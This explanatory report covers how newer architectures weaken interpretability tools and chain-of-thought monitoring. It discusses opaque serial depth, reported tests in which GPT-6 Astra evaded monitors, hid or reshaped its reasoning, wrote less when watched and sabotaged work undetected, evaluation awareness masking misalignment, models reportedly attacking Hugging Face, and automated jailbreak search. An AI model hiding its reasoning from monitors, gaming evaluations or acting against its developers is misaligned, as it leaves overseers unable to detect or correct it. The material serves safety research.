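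Direct attribution relies on addition even more heavily. After approximating the rescaling step, it multiplies each component's output by the column of $W_U$ for a token and treats the result as that component's contribution to the token's score. Herbst and colleagues call the additive structure the key property that makes such methods possible.

Kimi K3's Attention Residuals replace the plain sum with a weighted one, whose weights depend on the vectors. Suppose three blocks contribute 3, 1 and 2 in the direction of the word "Paris". In a standard transformer, the total is 6. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the total is 1.7, of which the first block supplies 0.6. If a researcher deletes that block's output, the weights may shift to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which gives a total of 1.5. The total has fallen by only 0.2, a third of the 0.6 predicted by attribution.

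The logit lens also becomes ambiguous, because there is no longer one obvious vector to apply it to. The running total restarts with each block, so applying the lens to it would leave out everything earlier blocks added. Applying the lens to the weighted sum that the next layer receives would include the earlier blocks, but weighted for that layer rather than for the final prediction.

DeepSeek's hyper-connections cause a different problem, because the model has several streams and mixes them at every layer. If $p_\ell$ lists how much of layer $\ell$'s output goes to each stream, and $M_m$ is the mixing table at layer $m$, the part that reaches the top is

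$$M_L M_{L-1} \cdots M_{\ell+1}\, p_\ell F_\ell.$$

In a standard transformer, all the mixing tables equal 1 and the expression reduces to $F_\ell$. Suppose instead that there are two streams, and a layer adds 4 to the first and nothing to the second. Each mixing step keeps 75% of a stream in place and moves 25% to the other. After two steps, the streams hold 2.5 and 1.5 of the original 4. A later layer that gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 receives 2.3, compared with 3.2 without mixing. The amounts differ from token to token because the mixing tables depend on the input.

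Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) come closest to an experiment in *Ablate and Rescue*. They trained and released a 781-million-parameter model with four such streams. They removed two streams at a time, restored one, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. With streams 0 and 2 removed, restoring stream 0 repaired 81% on average and restoring stream 2 repaired 75%, so the two were largely interchangeable. With streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 3 repaired 82%, but restoring stream 1 repaired only 67%.

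This redundancy probably helps probes, because a probe on one stream may find information that the others also hold. It probably hinders interventions, because removing a harmful direction from one stream might leave a working copy in another. Peng and colleagues warn that most interpretability methods assume a single stream, but did not test the logit lens, probes or steering vectors. No published experiment appears to have compared these tools on otherwise identical models with ordinary and altered residual connections.

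Some tools should be easier to adapt. Researchers could train a probe on all the streams at once, or on the combined vector that a layer receives. The tuned lens could learn part of the necessary correction, because it already fits a separate matrix to each layer. *MicroLens* (2026) describes another lens, the J-lens, which measures how small changes at one layer affect the top of the network and averages the result over ordinary web text. The J-lens doesn't assume that layer outputs add up, but averaging would hide any differences in how the model mixes its streams from one token to the next.

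### Tools that turn activations into text

Researchers use a probe to answer one question chosen in advance. Newer tools describe an activation in ordinary language, which makes them attractive when researchers don't know what to look for. The simplest, Patchscopes, need no training. As *MicroLens* explains, they insert a vector into a different prompt, where the model can put the vector's content into words. A researcher might insert it into a sentence that asks for a description. The method should work on any model that tolerates the insertion, although the best layer and prompt may differ.

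Activation oracles are language models trained to accept activations as part of their input and answer questions about them, such as whether another model is hiding a goal. Natural language autoencoders use two models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain much of the information in the activation.

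Both tools are specific to the model whose activations they interpret. The direction that represents French in one network may represent something unrelated in another, even if their vectors have the same number of dimensions. Researchers therefore have to collect new activations for each new model and retrain the oracle or both halves of the autoencoder. They can reuse the training procedure, the questions and many of the texts. If different models share much of their structure, a learned translation between their vectors might save some of this work.

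Moving a tool to a new architecture requires design decisions as well as retraining. A tool designed for one vector per token has to be modified to accept the matrix in a recurrent memory, and in a model with several residual streams, researchers have to choose which streams to include. In a looped transformer, the same layer produces a new vector on every pass, so a tool trained on the second pass might be inaccurate on the sixth.

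Mistakes would also be harder to notice than with a probe, because a badly adapted tool could still write fluent, plausible descriptions. Researchers could guard against this by repeating the Alice and Bob experiment on the new model. In that experiment they know both the true answer and the false one, so they could check which one the description contains.

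## Readable reasoning and the dispute over architectures that hide it

Developers who replace softmax attention with linear attention can keep using a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, but the monitor helps only if the chain of thought includes the reasoning that matters.

A model might write out its reasoning from habit, since it learned from human text in which people explain their steps. It might also do so because it can't solve the problem any other way. Training can change the habit, but whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends largely on its architecture. Korbak and colleagues based much of their case for monitoring on this need.

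### Why hard problems need written steps

A standard transformer can send a result from its top layer back to the bottom only by writing a token. So a model with 60 layers can do a lot of computation in parallel, but only about 60 layers' worth in sequence before it has to write something.

A thousand helpers can check a thousand sums at once, but they can't speed up a plan in which each move depends on the result of the last. Complexity theorists believe that circuits with few sequential steps can't solve certain planning problems unless the circuits are impossibly large.

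Much of what safety researchers fear involves this kind of planning. To start an unmonitored copy of itself, a model would probably have to work out a strategy, look for flaws and revise it. If it can do little of this internally, some of the plan has to appear in the text it writes. The argument doesn't cover harmful acts that take little thought, and a model could in principle hide a message in innocent-looking text.

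### Counting the hidden steps

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, turned this argument into a measurement in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers, and define depth as the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. They chose this over simply counting layers because people can disagree about what a layer is in an unfamiliar design.

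Adding eight numbers, for example, has a depth of three. The circuit adds four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding $n$ numbers has a depth of about $\log_2 n$. A unit that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the products and sets a negative result to zero has a depth of $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$.

Researchers mark the points in a computation that people can read, and opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through any of them. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. The size limit rules out a giant table that lists the output for every input.

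In a standard transformer, every written token is readable, so the longest hidden path is a single trip through the network. With $L$ layers, $T$ tokens and vectors of $D$ numbers, its length grows in proportion to

$$L(\log T + \log D).$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ steps for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the length adds only eight steps, and the bound at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens is 4,490. The bound for the 27-billion-parameter version is 11,662. These are upper bounds because nobody can search every equivalent circuit for the shallowest.

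Deciding what counts as readable is harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or whether training shaped the text mainly to resemble human writing. Both approaches leave room for judgement, and the resulting depth can change enormously depending on what is counted as readable.

### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

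Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, proposed a rule that leaves less to judgement. Under this rule, set out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a token counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce it from material people can understand, such as prose or code. Developers must also not have added tokens or vectors without such a meaning, or changed the model so that it treats its tokens as another kind of data. Training must not send gradients back through the token to the computation that produced it. The longest path between tokens that meet these conditions is the model's "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth", or NLS depth.

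A developer can apply this rule to a planned model before training it. But NLS depth doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it would stay the same even if reinforcement learning turned the model's reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to report NLS depth alongside direct tests of monitorability.

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

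$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

With 4,096 numbers per vector and a million tokens, the bracket comes to $48 + 20 + 17 = 85$ steps per layer. The next table applies this figure to three versions of an invented 60-layer model.

| Design (illustration) | Layers in sequence without readable text | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 60 | 5,100 |
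| Looped transformer that runs the middle 40 layers three times | 20 + 3 × 40 = 140 | 11,900 |
| Model that passes hidden states across 10,000 tokens | 60 × 10,000 = 600,000 | 51 million |

The last row describes latent reasoning, in which a model carries out intermediate steps as vectors instead of words. COCONUT, a method from Meta, does this by feeding the network's final vector back into the first layer. Other methods train the model to reason in invented tokens with no human meaning, or feed it a blend of several possible words. In each case, the total depth of computation is the depth of one pass through the network multiplied by the number of steps.

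Knowing only that a transformer is "looped" is not enough to tell whether its depth has doubled or increased a thousandfold. In the usual design, depth grows only with the number of loops. In a variant that shares one KV cache between different passes, a later token can start from results that an earlier token reached at the end of its loops. The hidden path can then continue from token to token, so its length grows with the text.

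Ordinary progress adds depth slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought that had a depth above 17,000. They estimate that current trends would increase depth by about 22% a year, doubling it every three to four years. The loop in the illustration would add as much depth as four years of this growth, and latent reasoning would add far more.

Depth figures are comparable only if researchers calculated them the same way. Redwood's method gives Gemma 3 1B a depth of 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's figure, mainly because Redwood allows more computation in a single operation.

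### How linear attention counts

Linear attention passes its memory from token to token without ever turning it into text, which might seem to break the argument completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that in a network with true recurrent blocks, hidden depth grows in proportion to $(L + T)\log D$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $T$ is the number of tokens. For a text of a million tokens, $T$ would be far larger than $L$.

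Mamba and Gated DeltaNet avoid most of this increase because their memory updates are linear. Suppose the memory holds one number, $S$. One token halves it and adds 6, and the next keeps 80% and adds 1. Together they give

$$0.8\,(0.5\,S + 6) + 1 = 0.4\,S + 5.8.$$

Two updates combine into one of the same form, and combining them doesn't require knowing $S$. A computer can therefore merge the updates for tokens 1 and 2 while it merges those for tokens 3 and 4, then merge the results, and so on. A million updates take about 20 rounds instead of a million steps. This shortcut doesn't work for an LSTM, because it applies a nonlinear function to its memory at every token.

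The definition uses the depth of the shallowest equivalent circuit, so running a model one token at a time does not increase its measured depth. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. DeltaNet layers add somewhat more depth because each merge involves multiplying matrices. Kimi K3, which uses a layer of this type, has significantly more depth per layer than ordinary transformers. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

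Hybrid models therefore raise opaque serial depth moderately, far less than latent reasoning does. This supports treating changes in how a model moves information between tokens separately from changes in how much it can compute without writing anything down. The two still overlap somewhat, since Kimi K3's new attention did add some opaque serial depth.

The measure can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth because its hyper-connections repeatedly rescale a small table of 16 numbers. This procedure adds about 100 steps each time it runs, and it runs twice in each of the model's 61 layers, for a total of about 12,200 steps. It has no learned parameters, so no planning can be hidden in it, and Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition.

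The effect of mixture of experts on depth is unclear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a model with experts and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model with a similar number of active parameters, and suggested that experts reduce depth. But their model with experts had only 28 layers. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used a calculator from Brown-Cohen's team and found a greater depth for a Gemma 4 model with experts (21,235) than for a larger dense Gemma 4 model (13,750).

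### DiffusionGemma, a test of hidden states

DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind's diffusion language model, is also based on the Gemma 4 model with experts. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Each step passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of the possible tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, the average is 60% of the vector for "cat" plus 40% of the vector for "dog". The model can therefore carry information about an alternative token from one step to the next without writing that token.

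If these vectors count as hidden, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model. If they count as readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would reduce the larger figure to about a third.)

Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors carry information that people can't read. They limited each vector's specific content to tokens with a probability above 3%, and DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Even after the first step, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a word that the model eventually wrote at or near that position. Most of the information therefore consisted of guesses about the final text, which a person could list and read.

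DiffusionGemma was also about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 in tests where a second model had to work out what had influenced an answer. But long answers span many blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, much as an ordinary transformer writes tokens. DiffusionGemma also never misbehaved in the one available test of detecting misconduct, so the comparison can't show how well a monitor would catch misconduct.

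Some reasoning did disappear from the final text. In one case, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the 3 didn't appear in the finished answer.

Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as having high depth, because its vectors don't meet their conditions. They expect tools for reading such vectors to work less well in larger models. Engels and colleagues partly share this concern, and warn that a different design or heavy reinforcement learning could make the vectors much more opaque. The two teams differ on what should count as evidence. Engels and colleagues tested whether a finished model's hidden states were readable, while Sheffield and colleagues want a rule that developers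 can apply before they build a model.

### What OpenAI confirmed about GPT-6 Astra

The argument became urgent on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a new technique that improved the model's performance but made it reveal less of its thinking. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) attributes the claim to an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who identified the technique as recurrent depth. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that people can't read.

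Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and co-author of Redwood's paper on NLS depth, wrote that if the news was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow the models' reasoning at all.

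Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki and Greenblatt both co-authored Korbak et al. (2025), a paper on chain-of-thought monitoring.

Pachocki's reply didn't settle whether Astra uses recurrence. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny it, and that OpenAI referred further questions back to his statement. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited how much the model uses looping. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer. The claim about depth therefore comes from OpenAI itself, while the claim that this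 depth is recurrent comes from an anonymous source and press accounts of what OpenAI researchers said.

If Pachocki's figure counts every hidden path, it rules out the most alarming designs. A model that passed hidden states across thousands of tokens, or used a loop with a shared cache, would be thousands of times deeper than GPT-4, not twice as deep. But the figure is consistent with a modest loop. OpenAI never published GPT-4's layer count, but if it was 60, a 60-layer Astra could run its middle 40 layers twice and reach a depth of 100.

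GPT-4 may also be a generous standard, since it dates from 2023 and OpenAI's later models could have been shallower. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. At their estimated rate of ordinary growth, that increase would take roughly three to six years.

### What the tests of Astra found

In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Six months later, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

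Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests in which one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did, such as whether a hint changed its answer. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72.

When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Astra wrote less, sometimes nothing, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote at length, but it didn't close everywhere. In one set of health questions, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons it wrote down seemed unrelated to the change.

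Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, but this offers little reassurance, partly because Astra hid its misconduct less skilfully in one of the tests. A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse than it had with Sol.

Other tests measured abilities that could help a model evade a monitor. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra competition mathematics problems and required it to answer without writing out any reasoning. The result is a time horizon, the number of minutes a person would need to solve problems that the model solves half the time. The institute and OpenAI also measured how often a model obeys instructions about its own chain of thought, such as an instruction to avoid certain words.

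| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeyed instructions about its reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Obeyed them in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

In one example, OpenAI told the models to think about anything except the question. Sol still discussed the answer, but Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. This control worries safety researchers because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it to mislead a monitor.

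The institute warned that some of the mathematics problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the 30.9-minute figure. It also had little time, didn't test Astra as an agent, and didn't measure whether Astra actually evades monitors.

OpenAI tested evasion, mostly by instructing the model to hide what it was doing. Astra evaded monitors more often than Sol, especially monitors that saw only its reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions caught far more, but they struggled to detect deliberately poor work. In one test, Astra wrote much less once OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, although nobody had asked it to hide anything.

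One result supports the argument from depth. OpenAI asked Astra to solve a mathematics problem secretly while it worked on a programming task. The team chose problems that Astra could solve only by writing between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that read everything always detected the secret work. Astra can do more reasoning without writing it down than earlier models can, but it still had to write out its long reasoning in text that a monitor could understand.

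The decline seems to have continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the system card, the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

### Did the architecture cause the decline?

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. This control increased during reinforcement learning, more than it had in earlier models. But OpenAI's assurance is about control, while critics of recurrent depth worry mainly about what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found that this ability had risen along with control.

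Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. Lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction after initial training, also improves this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The OpenAI team calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

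Pachocki had made a similar prediction in September, saying that monitoring could become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. draganover compiled further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and added that architectural improvements can increase this ability. So even a company that kept the standard transformer would see written reasoning become less necessary as its models improved.

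None of this shows how much of Astra's jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes came from recurrent depth, if Astra uses it. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but they consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. Measuring that contribution would require training two models on the same data, one with recurrent depth and one without, and comparing what each can do without writing out its reasoning.

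### Proposed responses

The most direct response is to prefer architectures that need written reasoning, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has proposed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues on grounds of accountability that developers shouldn't gain capability by making AI systems harder to scrutinise.

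The main objection is that companies would have to give up performance for a benefit that may not last. Looping lets a developer get more out of a smaller, cheaper model, so a company that avoids it could fall behind one that doesn't. Better prediction and more reinforcement learning could make reasoning harder to monitor even without looping. Sheffield and colleagues offer a partial answer. They suspect that researchers will find it easier to keep written reasoning legible and honest if models still have to rely on it.

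Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for evidence from companies instead of a ban. Companies would report the approximate depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. An outside evaluator could verify the figures without seeing the design by interviewing employees, if employees could also report false statements to the evaluator. Companies would also test whether their models can learn to hide their reasoning, give outside experts the full results, and publish a policy on how they trade off performance against monitorability.

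This would have settled much of the argument over Astra within days, but a company could disclose a very deep model and release it anyway. Depth is also an incomplete warning sign because, as Redwood Research acknowledges, agents could exchange information that nobody can read by sharing parts of their KV caches, which would add little depth. Redwood also accepts that companies would have to reveal some intellectual property.

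Commenters on a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, discussed having companies commit to a level of monitorability while leaving them free to choose the design. A company could then use a looped architecture if its model still passed the tests, and would have to act if a standard transformer failed them. OpenAI has similarly promised not to accept further decline in monitorability beyond a limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but the system card doesn't give the limit.

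Such a commitment is more practical if developers can restore monitorability after it declines. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a training stage that rewards a chain of thought $C$ for being informative about the model's output $Y$. The quantity it tries to increase is the mutual information,

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

where $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain a reader is about the output beforehand, and $H(Y \mid C)$ how uncertain the reader remains after reading the reasoning. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, for instance by training them to write less. It needs no monitor during training, which reduces the risk of teaching a model to fool one.

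A fixed level is useful only if the test is reliable. Astra's reasoning became less revealing when OpenAI asked it to be less monitorable, so a model can influence its own score. Astra couldn't raise its score on request, but a later model might learn to look more open in tests than it is in use. A developer also learns the score only after training the model, when it has already spent the money and has a strong reason to release the model.

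Joshua Achiam, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, thinks written reasoning is too fragile to rely on. On this view, researchers should focus on safeguards that would still work if models stopped writing out their reasoning. This position is stronger than it was a year ago, because there is evidence that models become harder to monitor even without a change of architecture. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activations, and training models to confess to misconduct.

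But these replacements aren't ready. Sheffield and colleagues judge that interpretability can't yet replace chain-of-thought monitoring, and they expect models with deep hidden reasoning to be even harder to interpret. Written reasoning is also still useful for investigating incidents. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

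## How researchers divide effort when the next architecture is uncertain

A researcher starting a project today often doesn't know which architecture the finished method will have to run on. One method may work well on current models but depend on their attention heads, while another achieves less but works on almost any design. A small calculation shows how the choice between them depends on the chance of a new architecture and on how much of the work would survive it.

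### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a method is worth $v$ on today's architecture. Let $p$ be the chance that the architecture changes before anyone uses the method, and $t$ the share of its value that transfers if it does. The expected value is

$$V = v\,[(1-p) + p\,t].$$

The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the formula. A specialised method, such as a detector built on attention heads, might have $v = 10$ and $t = 0.3$. A general method, such as a behavioural evaluation, might have $v = 7$ and $t = 0.95$. If the architecture is certain to stay the same, the specialised method wins by 10 to 7. If it is certain to change, the general method wins by 6.65 to 3. They are equal when

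$$10 - 7p = 7 - 0.35p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 0.45.$$

If 60% of the specialised method's value transfers instead of 30%, the break-even point rises to about 0.82. Two researchers who agree on the odds of a new architecture can therefore make different choices if they disagree about transfer. Transfer is easier to investigate than those odds, since anyone can test a method on existing hybrid models.

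A single $p$ lumps together new ways of moving information between tokens and new ways of computing without writing anything down. Suppose an attention-based detector keeps 30% of its value after a switch to linear attention and 90% after a switch to recurrent depth, while a chain-of-thought monitor keeps 95% and 30%. If linear attention has a 50% chance, recurrent depth has a 30% chance, and they don't arrive together, the detector keeps 62% of its value on average and the monitor about 77%. With the two chances swapped, the detector keeps 74% and the monitor about 64%. Someone choosing between these projects therefore needs to judge which change is more likely, because a general belief that architectures will change doesn't help.

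### Why a mix usually does better

Taken literally, the formula tells everyone to work on whichever method scores higher. That is poor advice for a whole field, because the hundredth person working on a method usually adds less than the first. Suppose the value of each method grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If a share $x$ of all effort goes to the specialised method, the total is

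$$a\sqrt{x} + b\sqrt{1-x}, \qquad \text{which is highest at} \qquad x = \frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2},$$

where $a = 10 - 7p$ and $b = 7 - 0.35p$ are the expected values from before.

| Chance of a new architecture | Best share for the specialised method |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 20% | 61% |
| 45% | 50% |
| 70% | 36% |
| 100% | 17% |

The best division of effort changes gradually with $p$, so a modest error in estimating $p$ does little harm. The square root is only a convenient choice, and splitting effort is still best under any function whose returns diminish strongly enough.

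Another reason to spread effort is that a single architectural change could devalue many projects at once. Suppose each of ten projects on attention heads has a 30% chance of losing most of its value. If those losses all depend on the same switch to linear attention, the chance that all ten projects lose most of their value is also 30%, compared with about six in a million if the risks were independent.

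This matters most if developers need some minimum amount of working protection. Leaving diminishing returns aside, a field that puts all its effort into the specialised method ends up with 10 units of protection if the architecture stays the same and 3 if it changes. An even split gives 8.5 or about 4.8. If the probability of a change is $p = 0.3$, the specialised field has the higher average, 7.9 against 7.4. But if anything below 4 is dangerous, the specialised field has a 30% chance of falling short, while the even split stays above 4 in both cases.

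The model leaves out a lot. It treats a change of architecture as a single event, but developers of open models have been replacing one part at a time. It takes $p$ as given, although developers who value existing safety tools could keep the architecture those tools work on. It doesn't account for how many people already work on each method or what they are good at. The least certain number may be $v$, because researchers often can't tell how much a method would reduce the risk even if the architecture never changed. The model also omits the timing of the benefit, the effort of redoing work and the indirect value of current research, though there is some evidence on each.

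### When the work pays off

The longer a method takes to become useful, the more likely a new architecture is to arrive first. Suppose the chance of a change is 20% each year. A method that developers use within six months faces a risk of about 11%, and one they use after three years faces a risk of 49%. In the example, the specialised method is worth 9.3 in the first case. In the second, it is worth 6.6, slightly less than the general method's 6.8. The two methods are worth the same if the specialised one takes about two years and eight months to come into use.

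Interpretability that already contributes to audits before a model's release is at the safe end of this range. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes an example. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

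Besides hiding the signs of a test, subtracting the vector could have caused some of the bad behaviour if the vector also contained concepts related to misalignment. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers have to check for it. Either way, the auditors learned before release that the 0% was unreliable, and a later change of architecture wouldn't undo that benefit.

Anthropic has since made this kind of work routine. In February 2026 it set a goal of using interpretability in its alignment assessments to get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). In an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported that all its recent system cards include evidence from interpretability.

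Programmes aimed at later systems carry more risk. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes a long-run aim of giving each advanced model a "brain scan" that would find most kinds of problem, including a tendency to deceive and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Amodei would bet strongly on interpretability becoming that reliable within five to ten years. At the assumed 20% a year, the chance of a new architecture arriving is 67% within five years and 89% within ten. A new architecture would threaten the tools built along the way more than the aim, because a team could pursue the same aim with new tools.

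Uncertainty about architecture can also be a reason to wait. The DeepMind team considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, but finds this hard to study productively because nobody knows what such models will look like. Work on today's experimental versions might be wasted. But if everyone waits, researchers will have no tested tools when the first widely used model of this kind appears.

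### What it costs to do the work again

The value of $t$ depends partly on budget, because researchers can often repeat work that doesn't transfer by itself. Suppose repeating the specialised method on a new architecture would restore nine-tenths of its original value. If we subtract 1 point for the work of repeating it, the method is worth 8 after the change instead of 3, which beats the general method whatever $p$ is. If we subtract 4 points, the method is worth 5, and the break-even point is about 0.65.

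AI systems are speeding up some of this work. Anthropic built an automated system that searches for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and compared it with a programme that paid outside experts to find them. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human programme took weeks to months. A developer could presumably run a similar search on a model with a new architecture, since the attacks consist of text.

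It is a favourable case, though, because anyone can check whether an attack succeeded. Interpretability has fewer such checks, and tools for recurrent memories have so far needed a different method for each type of layer. How much an AI assistant saves also depends on how much of the job it can do. Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has argued that if other tasks are a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. If a share $c$ of a project is coding and AI makes that part $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

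$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/s}.$$

If coding takes half of a project's time, making it ten times faster makes the whole project 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding could only double the speed. Repeating an experiment should speed up more than designing one, because the original researchers have already chosen the question and the method. If coding is 90% of a replication, the same tenfold speed-up makes the replication about five times as fast.

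But the same assistants help people design new architectures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up a leading developer. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

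Software progress must have sped up more than overall progress, because training compute also contributes. If compute supplied half of the earlier progress and keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If compute supplied a third, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reaches the same range for improvements to algorithms and architectures, then widens it to two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

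This makes an earlier change of architecture more likely, but it doesn't show that architectures are changing two or three times as often. Better training data, reinforcement learning methods and many small efficiencies also count as software progress, and a company could get most of its gains from those while keeping its current design. Outsiders can't check where the gains came from, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but the redactions also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

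If architectures did change twice as fast, the break-even point in the earlier example would move from two years and eight months to one year and four months. Safety researchers would also work faster, so the outcome depends on whether AI speeds up architecture research more than safety research. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Improving a model's benchmark score is such a task, but deciding whether a circuit explains a model's deception usually isn't. AI therefore seems likely to shorten the life of specialised tools more than it shortens the time needed to rebuild the hardest ones.

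Even safety work that is easy to repeat on a new architecture can come too late. When Anthropic set its goal for alignment assessments, it had high confidence in the behavioural part but only moderate confidence in the interpretability part, and warned that it might not have time to apply interpretability to a new frontier model before release. It also allows staff to start using a new model internally before the audit is complete, as long as the audit follows within a reasonable period. A new architecture would probably lengthen the delay, and the company would have to rely on behavioural tests until the other tools were ready.

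### Help with the next generation

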